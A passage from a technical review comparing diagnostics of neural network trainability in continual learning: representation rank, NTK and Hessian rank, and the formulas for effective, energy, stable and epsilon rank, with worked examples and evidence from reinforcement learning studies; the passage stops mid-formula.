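# Diagnostic metrics for network trainability: representation rank, active-neuron fraction, NTK rank and Hessian rank compared

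## What trainability is and how it is measured

Trainability is the extent to which further gradient-based training reduces a neural network's loss, a measure of its errors, on a given task. It usually isn't a concern in ordinary practice, where engineers start from small random parameters, train once on a fixed dataset and then leave the network unchanged. But a robot in a changing house, or a language model that has to absorb new facts, would have to keep learning, and networks trained on one task after another often become worse at learning. They need more training steps for later tasks than for earlier ones, or finish them with higher error. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity.

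Apart from the optimiser's internal state, training changes only a network's parameters, so any damage to trainability must lie there. Researchers therefore hope to find a diagnostic, a number computed from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training) that indicates how well the network will learn next. Four candidates recur in the literature: the rank of the network's internal representations, the fraction of its neurons that are active, the rank of its neural tangent kernel and the rank of its Hessian.

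### How large the loss is

The most extensive demonstration comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, to create a stream of tasks called Continual ImageNet. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. On each task, a convolutional network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. Because the pairs are random, later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a lasting fall in accuracy means that the network has become worse at learning.

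On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates they were worse. The preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports a drop from 89% to 77%. Guessing gives 50%, so the network was still learning and had kept roughly 70% of its margin over chance.

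A second experiment used a more modern design, an 18-layer residual network that learned to classify CIFAR-100 images as new classes were added five at a time. After each addition, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped up to 40 classes, but at 100 classes the incrementally trained network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch. Removing batch normalisation, a standard aid to training, reduces accuracy by about as much. The decline is not inevitable, since networks with a penalty on large weights kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks on Continual ImageNet.

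Larger language models lose trainability later than smaller ones. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per language. After each full cycle, they measured how fast a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The smallest models got worse at learning it from the first cycle on, while one of 83 million parameters began to get worse only after the seventh. All the models eventually lost some of this ability.

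### Forgetting, generalisation and capacity

Loss of plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task does worse on the old ones. A network that forgot everything after each task would still have perfect trainability if it learned every new task as fast as a freshly initialised network.

Poor generalisation is harder to separate from poor trainability, because many authors call both a loss of plasticity. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) distinguish trainability, the ability to reduce the loss on current data, from generalisability, the ability to do well on unseen data. They cite Ash and Adams (2020), who found that networks starting from pre-trained weights converge faster but generalise worse. The Continual ImageNet figures are accuracies on test images, so they reflect both abilities.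 Dohare and colleagues attribute the loss of plasticity they observed largely to a declining ability to optimise new objectives, and leave open whether the same mechanism causes both kinds of loss.

Trainability differs from capacity, which is the range of functions that a network can represent with some setting of its parameters. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network with a billion parameters may be able to represent a rich class of functions and still be untrainable, because all its neurons are stuck where their output no longer responds to the input and gradient descent cannot reach the solution. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) reports the reverse case. A deep linear network had a high error on every task in a stream of randomly labelled images,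 but the error stayed constant, so the network lacked capacity but had not lost plasticity. Loss of plasticity is therefore judged by the trend in error or by comparison with a fresh network. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an inability to optimise as effectively as a randomly initialised network, and adds that it need not be permanent, since training may lead the parameters into a bad region and out again.

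### What a diagnostic is made from

A network passes an input, such as the pixels of an image, through layers of neurons to produce an output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and applies a fixed function to it, usually ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. The weights of all the layers together form the parameter vector θ.

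The loss L(θ) is the average discrepancy between a network's outputs and the labels over the examples of a task, where θ is the network's parameters. Its gradient g contains the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent updates the parameters many times, each time replacing θ with θ − ηg, where η is a small number called the learning rate. It usually estimates g from a small random batch of examples.

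Behind the gradient lies a larger object, the Jacobian J, which holds the rate of change of every output with respect to every parameter. The chain rule gives

g = Jᵀr,

where r lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. If the loss is half the squared error, r is simply prediction minus label, divided by the number of examples. The labels enter only through r. One may think of J as the changes of output that the parameters can bring about, and of r as the changes that the task calls for. Learning stalls when the product Jᵀr is zero, and that can happen although neither factor is.

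The Hessian H, finally, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and describes how the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. For a small step,

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg.

If η is 0.1 and ‖g‖² is 4, the middle term reduces the loss by 0.4. Curvature cancels 0.1 of that reduction when gᵀHg is 20. When gᵀHg is 80, it cancels all of it, and the step doesn't lower the loss.

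Representation rank and active-neuron fraction are computed from the activations, the rank of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) from the Jacobian, and Hessian rank from the Hessian H. The activations and Jacobian depend only on the checkpoint and the inputs, so the first three diagnostics don't depend on the labels. If two tasks use the same images with different labels, each of these three diagnostics has the same value for both tasks, even if the network would perform very differently on them.

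### Three measures of the target

Testing a diagnostic requires a separate measure of trainability, and papers differ in which one they use. Lewandowski and colleagues train the network for a fixed number of updates on each task, then record its average error over all the examples of that task. If this final error rises from task to task, the network is losing plasticity. The measure ignores how quickly the error fell during the task. Several other groups report the average error during the task instead. Lewandowski and colleagues prefer the final error because every change of task causes an unavoidable jump in error, and a larger jump raises the average even if the network finishes each task with the same error as before. However, comparing final errors across tasks requires the tasks to be equally hard, which is why Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose a separate probe task.

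A probe task is also the basis of the definition in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. Lyle and colleagues interrupt training, copy the parameters, train the copy on invented regression problems for 2,000 steps with the usual optimiser, and then resume the original run. The targets come from a second, randomly initialised network: they multiply its output by 100,000, take the sine, and add the current mean prediction of the network under test, so as not to favour fresh networks, whose predictions lie near zero. After so large a multiplication the sine oscillates extremely fast, and even similar inputs receive practically unrelated targets. The plasticity of a checkpoint is

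P(θ) = b − (expected loss after the 2,000 steps),

where the baseline b is the loss of some trivial predictor, for instance the variance of the targets. Since b drops out when one subtracts the P of one checkpoint from that of another, comparisons depend on final loss alone. The measure rewards the ability to bend predictions in arbitrary directions. Features from earlier tasks that would help on a related task earn little credit, because nothing in the targets is related to anything. Lyle and colleagues concede that other targets might give other numbers.

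Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tie the measure to the actual target task. Their k-step gain is the fraction of the initial loss that k steps of gradient descent remove:

gain = (L(θ) − E[L(θₖ)]) / L(θ).

Here θₖ denotes the parameters after k steps, and E the average over the random choice of batches. The gain is defined as zero if the initial loss is zero. They estimate the average from 128 repetitions, with k equal to 1, 10 or 100. They divide by the initial loss because a checkpoint close to convergence has little loss left to remove. Its absolute reduction in loss would make it look untrainable next to a random network, even if it removed a larger share of its remaining loss.

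An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three checkpoints train for the same number of steps on the same task, and the baseline is 1.0.

| Checkpoint | Loss before | Loss after | Baseline minus final loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% |

B is better than A by final error, and therefore by the baseline formula, but A is better by gain. Checkpoint C shows the reason for dividing gain by initial loss. Training lowers C's loss by only 0.4, compared with 1.2 for A, but that is four fifths of C's initial loss.

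Dividing the drop in loss by the initial loss can also overstate how much a network has learned. In a ten-class problem with cross-entropy loss, a network that spreads its probability evenly over the classes has a loss of about 2.3. A network that is still confident of the previous task's labels may start at 10. If it unlearns that confidence and its loss falls to 2.3, it scores a gain of 77% without having learned anything about the new task.

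The length of the trial also affects the result. When Lyle and colleagues plotted learning curves from successive checkpoints, the later curves were shallower but did not level off early at a high loss, so a short trial will find a deficit that a longer one might partly make up. Longer training does not seem to remove the deficit entirely, since Lewandowski and colleagues allowed up to 400 passes through the data per task and still saw the loss of plasticity, somewhat delayed. A network can also become more trainable than it was at random initialisation. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, the k-step gain rose quickly at first, perhaps because the network learned something from early tasks that it could use in later ones, and then slowly declined.

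### The test streams

Besides Continual ImageNet, most of the evidence on the four diagnostics comes from three artificial streams of tasks. Two of them use MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In Permuted MNIST, each task applies one new random rearrangement of the pixels to all the images and keeps the correct labels. Dohare and colleagues ran up to 800 such tasks, showing each image once. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. In random-label MNIST, the images stay the same and each task gives them new random labels. The network can only memorise these labels because there is no pattern to learn, so the stream tests trainability separately from generalisation. Lewandowski and colleagues used 51,200 images and 40,000 updates per task.

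Slowly-Changing Regression is a test problem small enough to run on one processor core in 15 minutes. The input is a string of bits. Some are random for every example, and the others stay fixed except that one of them flips after a set number of examples. A fixed network with 100 hidden neurons computes the correct output. The learner in the original study has only five, too few to represent the target function, so it has to keep adjusting its approximation to suit the current inputs. Some error is therefore due to limited capacity, and only growth in the error counts as loss of plasticity. With ReLU neurons, the error grew to the level of a linear model's.

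The abrupt changes in the MNIST streams probably exaggerate the problem. Liu and Mou gradually blended old tasks into new ones and found that networks kept their plasticity for longer. In 2024 Lyle and colleagues had found something similar with random labels on the CIFAR-10 image set. For the same total number of relabellings, replacing 1% of the labels at a time did almost no harm, and the harm grew as larger fractions were replaced at once. Abrupt change cannot be the only cause, though, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also observed loss of plasticity in language models that trained on a constant mixture of languages.

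### Accompanying, predicting, causing

The weakest claim one can make for a diagnostic is that it changes alongside the loss of plasticity. On Permuted MNIST, Dohare and colleagues found that as accuracy declined, the weights grew, more neurons went dead (output zero on every input) and the rank of the representations fell. They rightly call these changes correlates. Within a single run, almost any quantity that drifts steadily will correlate with a steady decline, including the number of tasks seen so far. The correlates can also miss a loss of plasticity. Dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, made the loss worse but left all three measures about where they were under ordinary training.

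To test whether a diagnostic predicts trainability, researchers must compute it on a set of checkpoints, train each one further, and check whether the diagnostic ranked them correctly. The task count would fail this test if the checkpoints came from different runs, since a network with a penalty on large weights may learn better at its 2,000th task than one without it at its 500th. Wang and colleagues argue that diagnostics should be tested this way as well as on how well they explain past training. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports a practical version of the test for a measure related to how far the loss falls when a network fits random labels. In transfer learning on time series, the checkpoints that scored highest on this measure adapted better than those with the lowest validation loss.

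A causal claim implies that changing the quantity would change the network's ability to learn. A predictor need not meet that condition, and Lyle and colleagues accept that a quantity that only correlates with plasticity can be useful for diagnosis. They require a cause to correlate with plasticity consistently across tasks, kinds of input and optimisers. Experiments that vary the suspected cause by degrees are a more direct test. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random targets shifted by a constant, then on new targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new targets. It is often hard to infer causes from successful remedies. Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, repeatedly resets little-used neurons to random values and preserves plasticity very well. But it simultaneously keeps weights small, neurons active and rank high,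 so its success is not evidence for any one of these over the others.

Papers in the field tend to mix claims about correlation, prediction and causation. Lewandowski and colleagues write both that a falling Hessian rank co-occurs with the loss of plasticity and that it explains the loss. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, report that a collapse of the Hessian's spectrum precedes the failure to learn. A predictor needs that timing, but the word "drives" implies causation. They also derive conditions for successful training in a linearised network, but the causal claim still has to be tested in the networks that people actually train.

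## Turning a spectrum into a rank

Three of the four diagnostics are matrix ranks, computed on a layer's activations, the neural tangent kernel or the Hessian. The rank is meant to count the matrix's independent directions. Papers on trainability use "rank" for several different quantities, and the choice between them can change which of two networks has the higher rank.

### Singular values and exact rank

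Recording the activations of a layer with d neurons on n inputs gives a representation matrix with n rows and d columns. Each row is a point in d-dimensional space. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how far these points spread from the origin along a set of perpendicular axes. The first axis points in the direction of greatest spread, the second in the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to the first, and so on. The square of the i-th singular value, σᵢ², is the sum of the points' squared coordinates on axis i. Together, the singular values form the spectrum of the matrix.

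The kernel and the Hessian are symmetric square matrices, and authors usually describe them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The kernel has no negative eigenvalues, so its singular values and eigenvalues are the same. The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, in directions where the loss curves downwards, and a rank based on singular values counts them in the same way as positive ones.

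The exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If a layer has three neurons and the third always outputs the sum of the other two, its exact rank is 2. Adding a random error of about one millionth to every activation raises the exact rank to 3, even though the activation vectors still lie almost in a plane. Activations in a trained network almost never satisfy such a relation exactly, so the exact rank tends to stay close to its maximum unless neurons die and leave columns of zeros.

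A useful rank must therefore discount small values, but no rule for doing so is safe in every case, because size alone is not enough to tell whether a value comes from signal or noise. Kritchman and Nadler (2008), who work on noisy measurements, write that all methods for determining a rank aim to distinguish small eigenvalues due to signal from large ones due to noise.

### Four ways to discount small values

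The epsilon-rank replaces zero with a positive threshold ε:

epsilon-rank = number of eigenvalues λᵢ above ε.

Numerical software also has to treat values below some tolerance as zero, even when computing an exact rank. For the kernel of their linearised network, Prakash and colleagues derive ε from the learning rate and the number of training steps, so that the count includes only directions in which the error can shrink by a chosen factor within those steps. For the Hessian, they set ε to 0.03 and divide the count by the number of parameters.

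A second measure needs no threshold. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted to solve problems in signal processing where one adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient methods cannot minimise the exact rank, which jumps from one whole number to the next, so they proposed a continuous substitute. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, treat the resulting shares as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

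effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

The entropy of m equal shares is ln m, so a matrix with m equal singular values and no others has an effective rank of m. If the m values are unequal, the effective rank is less than m. Del Giudice (2020) describes this kind of quantity as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank. Their example is four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation ρ and opposite variables ρ². The exact rank of the correlation matrix is 4 for any ρ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. By their formula, the effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0, about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9. They also tested the effective rank on noisy data, in a problem where the correct parameter value made a 3 × 3 matrix lose rank. The smallest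 singular value was almost useless for finding that value, and the effective rank did clearly better. However, the test concerned only where each measure reached its minimum, and noise can still change the value of the effective rank.

The third measure, the energy rank, is the number of largest singular values that one needs to reach 99% of their total. It comes in two versions:

plain energy rank = smallest k with σ₁ + … + σₖ ≥ 0.99 Σⱼ σⱼ,

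squared energy rank = smallest k with σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.99 Σⱼ σⱼ².

*Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the source that later papers cite, summed squared singular values. It studied programs that learn to play Atari video games by predicting the value of each possible action. In tables of predictions for 32 game situations and 18 actions, about three singular values or fewer were usually enough to reach 99% of the total. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) applied the 99% rule to the last hidden layer of networks that predict these values, but summed plain singular values. On Atari, the count often fell to between 20 and 100 for layers of 512 neurons. Lewandowski and colleagues also sum plain values, while Wang and colleagues sum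 squares.

Squaring matters most when a spectrum has a long tail. If a spectrum has one singular value of 10 and ninety of 0.1, the tail makes up almost half of the plain sum, and the plain energy rank is 90. In the sum of squares, the tail accounts for less than 1%, and the squared energy rank is 1. The plain rank is badly misleading if the ninety small values are noise, but the squared rank leaves them out even if they are weak features that a later task could use.

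Stable rank, finally, compares the whole spectrum with its largest member:

stable rank = Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ₁².

It takes the least computation of these measures. The numerator is the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so the main computation is finding the largest singular value, as the blog post *Matrix Effective Rank* explains, and the full spectrum isn't needed.

Papers use these names inconsistently. "Effective rank" means the entropy measure in Roy and Vetterli and in Wang and colleagues, but the plain 99% count in Kumar and colleagues and in Lewandowski and colleagues. Dohare and colleagues use "effective rank" for the entropy measure and "stable rank" for the plain 99% count. Prakash and colleagues also call Lewandowski's measure "stable rank", although it is unrelated to the ratio above. Wang and colleagues' term "energy rank" avoids the confusion if one specifies whether the values are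 plain or squared.

### One spectrum, many ranks

The four measures give different ranks for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and nine of 1. The singular values add up to 19, and 99% of that is 18.81. The nine largest add up to only 18, so the plain energy rank is 10. The squares add up to 109, and 99% of that is 107.91. The nine largest squares add up to 108, so the squared energy rank is 9. For the effective rank, the largest value's share of the sum is 10/19 and the others are 1/19 each. The entropy of these shares is about 1.73, so the effective rank is its exponential, about 5.7. The stable rank is 109/100, or 1.09.

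The table also gives the ranks after two changes to the spectrum: multiplying every value by 3, and squaring every value.

| Measure | 10 and nine 1s | Tripled: 30 and nine 3s | Squared: 100 and nine 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plain energy rank | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Squared energy rank | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Stable rank | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.0009 |
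| Epsilon-rank, ε = 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

All of these answers are correct, since the matrix has ten directions and one of them dominates. But the choice of measure can change which of two matrices has the higher rank. A second matrix with six equal singular values has an energy rank, an effective rank and a stable rank of 6. The first matrix ranks higher than the second by either energy rank, but lower by effective rank or stable rank. Two studies could therefore examine the same two networks and disagree about which one has lost more rank.

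The choice of threshold affects the rank as much as the choice of formula. Lowering the energy threshold from 99% to 90% reduces the first matrix's squared energy rank from 9 to 1, because the largest value alone provides 92% of the sum of squares. Lowering ε from 2 to 0.5 raises the same matrix's epsilon-rank from 1 to 10.

### From features to kernels

The last column of the table shows the effect of going from a matrix Z to ZZᵀ, the matrix of inner products between its rows. The eigenvalues of ZZᵀ are the squares of the singular values of Z. The neural tangent kernel is such a product, with the Jacobian as Z. Wang and colleagues analyse a two-layer network whose output weights are all zero, so changes to the hidden weights have no immediate effect on the output. The kernel then consists of inner products between activations, and its singular values are exactly the squares of those of the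 representation matrix. If the representations had the spectrum above, their squared energy rank would be 9 and the kernel's would be 1.

Such lopsided spectra are normal for ReLU networks, because their activations are never negative and so lie to one side of the origin. When Wang and colleagues give the hidden layer of their network random weights and feed it n inputs, each with a single active component, the expected kernel has one eigenvalue that is n + 1 times as large as each of the other n − 1. For 200 inputs, these eigenvalues give a squared energy rank of 196 for the representations and 1 for the kernel. The kernel's effective rank is about 28 and its exact rank is 200. Since a freshly initialised network can have a kernel with a squared energy rank of 1, that value is not necessarily a sign of damage.

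The same issue affects published values of the Hessian rank. Lewandowski and colleagues and Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessian of large networks with a matrix G whose columns are the loss gradients of single examples, and compute the rank of GᵀG. Lewandowski and colleagues sum the singular values of GᵀG, which are the squares of those of G. Wang and colleagues square these values again before summing, which gives fourth powers of the singular values of G. If G had one singular value of 10 and nine of 1, the first method would give a Hessian rank of 9 and the second a rank of 1.

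### Scale

Multiplying a matrix by a constant changes its epsilon-rank but none of the other measures, which depend on ratios between singular values or, for exact rank, on which singular values are zero. Ignoring scale is convenient when two matrices have different units, but a kernel that shrinks evenly to a thousandth of its size keeps the same effective rank while the network learns far more slowly.

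One remedy is to report the scale separately. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the neural tangent kernel by its trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and by the effective rank of the eigenvalues after division by the trace. On MNIST the trace grew throughout training while the effective rank fell for much of it, and neither number alone would have shown both changes.

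The epsilon-rank depends on both the scale and the shape of the spectrum. It falls when a few directions come to dominate the rest, and also when the whole matrix shrinks, and one can't tell which happened from the count alone. The rank also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged. Summing over 100 examples makes the Hessian 100 times as large as averaging does, so the same ε = 0.03 can give a different rank. A threshold that depends on the learning rate avoids this problem if one also divides the learning rate by 100 when summing, which is necessary to keep the training steps the same.

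### Sample size

A matrix with n rows and d columns has at most min(n, d) nonzero singular values, and this limit applies to every measure above. The Atari tables of Yang and colleagues could not have had a rank above 18, however varied the game. Dohare and colleagues estimated effective rank from 2,000 random images, so even a layer with 10,000 neurons could have had an estimated effective rank of at most 2,000.

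For the Hessian, the cap is usually far lower than the size of the matrix. On Permuted MNIST, Wang and colleagues computed the representation ranks from 10,000 inputs but the Hessian rank from only 128 gradients, for a network with roughly 100,000 parameters. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation underestimates the rank for this reason, and report it as a share of the maximum because they are interested in relative decline. Dividing by the maximum rescales the results to between 0 and 1, but it does not recover the curved directions that the sample missed. If the true number of these directions fell from 5,000 to 500, the exact rank of a matrix built from 128 gradients could remain at 128 throughout.

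The number of inputs affects the effective rank even when it does not limit the exact rank. For example, if the activations of 100 neurons are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and equal variance, all 100 directions are equally important. The effective rank is about 80 when measured on 100 inputs, because some directions look larger than others by chance, and rises to almost exactly 100 on 10,000 inputs.

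## Representation rank

Representation rank is the easiest of the three ranks to compute because it needs no gradients. One passes a batch of n inputs through the checkpoint, forms the representation matrix Φ of a layer with d neurons, and applies one of the rank formulas to its singular values. *Plasticine* (2025), a software toolkit for research on loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning, includes the plain energy rank as a metric called "stable rank".

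Computing the singular values takes a number of operations proportional to nd² or n²d, whichever is smaller. For 2,000 inputs and 512 neurons, nd² is about 500 million, roughly the number of multiplications needed to pass the same batch through one fully connected layer of that width. The amount of computation matters only if one computes the rank throughout training. Prakash and colleagues adjust networks during training to keep their rank high, and they limit the computation by doing so only at intervals.

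### Layer, batch and centring

Most studies measure the rank of the last hidden layer, since the network's output is a linear function of that layer's activations. Dohare and colleagues instead report an average effective rank for the whole network. An average can hide a collapse in one layer, because ranks of 400, 400 and 10 have the same mean as three ranks of 270.

The rank also depends on the inputs, especially in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) sampled its inputs from the replay buffer, a store of situations the agent has recently met. As the agent improves, it meets more varied situations, which would tend to raise the rank even if the network stayed the same. A stable rank could therefore hide a decline in the network. Using the same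 inputs for every checkpoint avoids this problem, but those inputs may no longer resemble what the network has to learn from.

The usual formulas don't centre the matrix by subtracting each neuron's mean activation, although doing so can change the result drastically. One example is a layer of 100 ReLU neurons whose weighted sums are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. Their activations are never negative, so the direction in which all the neurons are active together has a singular value about seven times as large as each of the others. On a large batch, the stable rank (the ratio defined earlier, not *Plasticine*'s count) is about 3 and the effective rank about 93. After centring, both are 100. Centring makes sense for a network whose output has a bias (a trainable constant), because the bias can already produce any constant prediction. The number of dimensions available to such an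 output layer is the rank of the centred matrix plus one.

### The output-layer argument

The theoretical case for representation rank starts from a network in which only the output layer still learns. With one output and output weights w, the predictions on the n inputs form the vector

ŷ = Φw.

Every possible ŷ is a weighted sum of the columns of Φ, so it lies in the column space of Φ, whose dimension is the exact rank r. If the target vector y lies outside this space, the output layer can at best reach the nearest point in it. The distance from that point to y remains as error, however long that layer is trained.

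If the target vector y points in a random direction, a space of r dimensions captures on average a fraction r/n of its squared length. With n = 1,000 inputs and predictions that start at zero, a representation of rank 500 lets the output layer remove half of the squared error on average, and one of rank 20 only 2%. Natural targets are not random, though. A single feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs has rank 1 and is enough to tell cats from dogs, but it is useless for telling indoor photographs from outdoor ones. Low rank limits the variety of targets the output layer can fit, but the layer may still be able to fit the next target.

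One reason to ignore small singular values is that gradient descent reduces the error in their directions slowly. If the loss is half the mean squared error, each step multiplies the error in the direction belonging to σᵢ by 1 − ησᵢ²/n, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, 44 steps remove more than 99% of that error if σᵢ/√n = 1, but 1,000 steps remove only about 1% if σᵢ/√n = 0.01. Lyle and colleagues use a form of epsilon-rank called feature rank, which counts the singular values of Φ/√n above 0.01, so it leaves out directions that the output layer would learn this slowly.

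The argument weakens once the earlier layers learn too, because their training changes Φ. To first order, the predictions then change by

Δŷ = ΦΔw + (ΔΦ)w.

The first term stays within the column space of Φ, but the second can leave it. Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights, so Φ has rank 1. If their output weights are 1 and −1, gradient descent pushes their incoming weights in opposite directions, and the rank normally rises to 2 after a single step. If both output weights are 1, Φ starts out the same, but the neurons receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the rank stays at 1.

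Low rank is more serious when dead neurons cause it. A small change in a dead neuron's incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so its column of ΔΦ is also zero and the neuron contributes nothing to the second term.

### Rank collapse in value-based reinforcement learning

Kumar and colleagues found the collapse in value-based reinforcement learning, where a network learns to predict the total future reward of each action. The network is usually trained on bootstrapped targets, each of which is the reward just received plus what an earlier copy of the network predicts for the next situation. The targets therefore keep changing during training even if the game stays the same.

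In Atari games, simulated robots and a small grid world, the plain energy rank dropped after an initial period, and the agents' scores generally dropped with it. For agents that learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded games, four times as much data did not prevent the rank collapse. For agents that collected their own data, taking more gradient steps between actions made the rank fall earlier and lowered their scores.

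The rank did not collapse when Kumar and colleagues removed bootstrapping and trained the network on the rewards that actually followed each action. They attribute the difference to repeated smoothing. In their simplified model, each round of training is a kernel regression with a penalty c, which keeps a fraction g/(g + c) of any pattern in the targets whose kernel eigenvalue is g. With c = 1, a pattern with eigenvalue 10 keeps 91% of its size and one with eigenvalue 0.1 keeps 9%. If the predictions serve as the next targets, the ratio between the two patterns grows tenfold in every round. Adding rewards to the targets restores some of the weak patterns, so the rank can rise from one round to the next while declining overall.

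To test whether the collapse harms learning, Kumar and colleagues computed the correct values in the grid world and fitted them with a linear function of Φ. The error of this fit rose steadily as the rank fell, which confirms the output-layer argument. But the earlier layers were frozen during the fit, so it did not show whether the whole network could still have learned the values. In the Atari game Seaquest, where all layers were training, the error on the bootstrapped targets also rose. This is closer to a loss of trainability, although the targets changed over time and may have become harder to fit.

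In one control experiment, Kumar and colleagues reinitialised the network at the start of every round, and its rank still collapsed. Only the targets carried over between rounds, so damage inherited through the parameters cannot explain the collapse. At least in this setting, a low rank can reflect what the network has just learned rather than damage built up over long training.

### Falling rank and the ability to fit new targets

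Lyle and colleagues ran a more direct test of the ability to learn. They trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised target network, which they replaced with a new one 30 times. With a fixed number of training steps per target, small networks fitted later targets worse than early ones, while networks with about a million parameters fitted later targets better.

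They then trained checkpoints from three kinds of Atari agent on random targets of the same kind. In most games, later checkpoints were modestly worse at fitting these targets. Feature rank declined consistently only in games where rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but the ability to fit new targets also declined in games with frequent rewards.

A very low rank was a better warning sign. In games where Rainbow, a standard agent, stays below human level, agents with low feature rank reached less than half of the average human score, and those with high rank tended to do better. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough rank appears to be necessary for progress but not sufficient. In one of their examples, an agent learned to play a variant of Pong only after its collapsed representation had regained its rank through ordinary training, which shows that a collapse is not always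 permanent.

Outside reinforcement learning, the main evidence comes from Dohare and colleagues, who observed effective rank falling on Permuted MNIST. They suggest that gradient descent tends to find a low-rank solution to each task, which then becomes the starting point for the next. Most hidden neurons in such a network provide little or no useful information for a new task. They describe many neurons in their trained networks as dormant, overcommitted and similar to each other. They present falling rank as only a partial explanation.

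### When the correlation disappears

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested the link between rank and game scores over a much wider range of networks. They used the plain energy rank, as Kumar and colleagues had. Among Atari agents that used the same learning algorithm and differed only in learning rate, within a small range, higher rank correlated with higher scores. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed rank scored as well as the best in the narrow comparison, and some with high rank scored poorly.

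The activation function accounts for part of the difference. Gulcehre and colleagues trained 256 configurations on two games, some with ReLU neurons and some with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. Among the ReLU networks, those with above-median rank had normalised scores about 0.09 higher in Asterix and 1.15 higher in Gravitar. Among the tanh networks, the differences were 0.01 and 0.19. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67, and reducing the learning rate to a tenth lowered it by about 54. If a comparison mixes these settings, differences in rank may mainly reflect the settings.

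A low rank also indicated different things at different times in the same run. Rank often collapsed to single digits within the first few updates, then rose again as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some long runs it collapsed a second time, usually together with the score. Many neurons were dead in the second collapse but few in the first. A checkpoint from the first collapse would look untrainable by its rank, even though the network did most of its learning afterwards.

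High rank did not guarantee good play either. Networks trained to imitate the recorded player kept a higher rank than networks trained by value prediction, but scored lower. In another experiment, Gulcehre and colleagues copied an agent partway through training, froze the original, and trained the copy on games the original played. The copy's rank stayed level while its score collapsed.

Gulcehre and colleagues also tried using rank to choose the best of 12 learning rates. After 2 million updates, choosing the network with the highest rank gave an average regret (the shortfall from the best choice) of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the one with the fewest dead neurons. After 20 million updates, rank did worse, at 0.40 compared with 0.25. They call both metrics unreliable for choosing between agents, since one would have to know in advance which to trust.

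All these results concern scores, which also depend on how well an agent handles unfamiliar situations, so an agent can play badly and still be easy to train further. The study is therefore stronger evidence against inferring performance from rank than against inferring trainability from it. However, much of the original evidence for rank also consisted of game scores.

### Raising the rank directly

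If low rank causes the loss of trainability, raising it should help. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss,

σ₁² − σ_d²,

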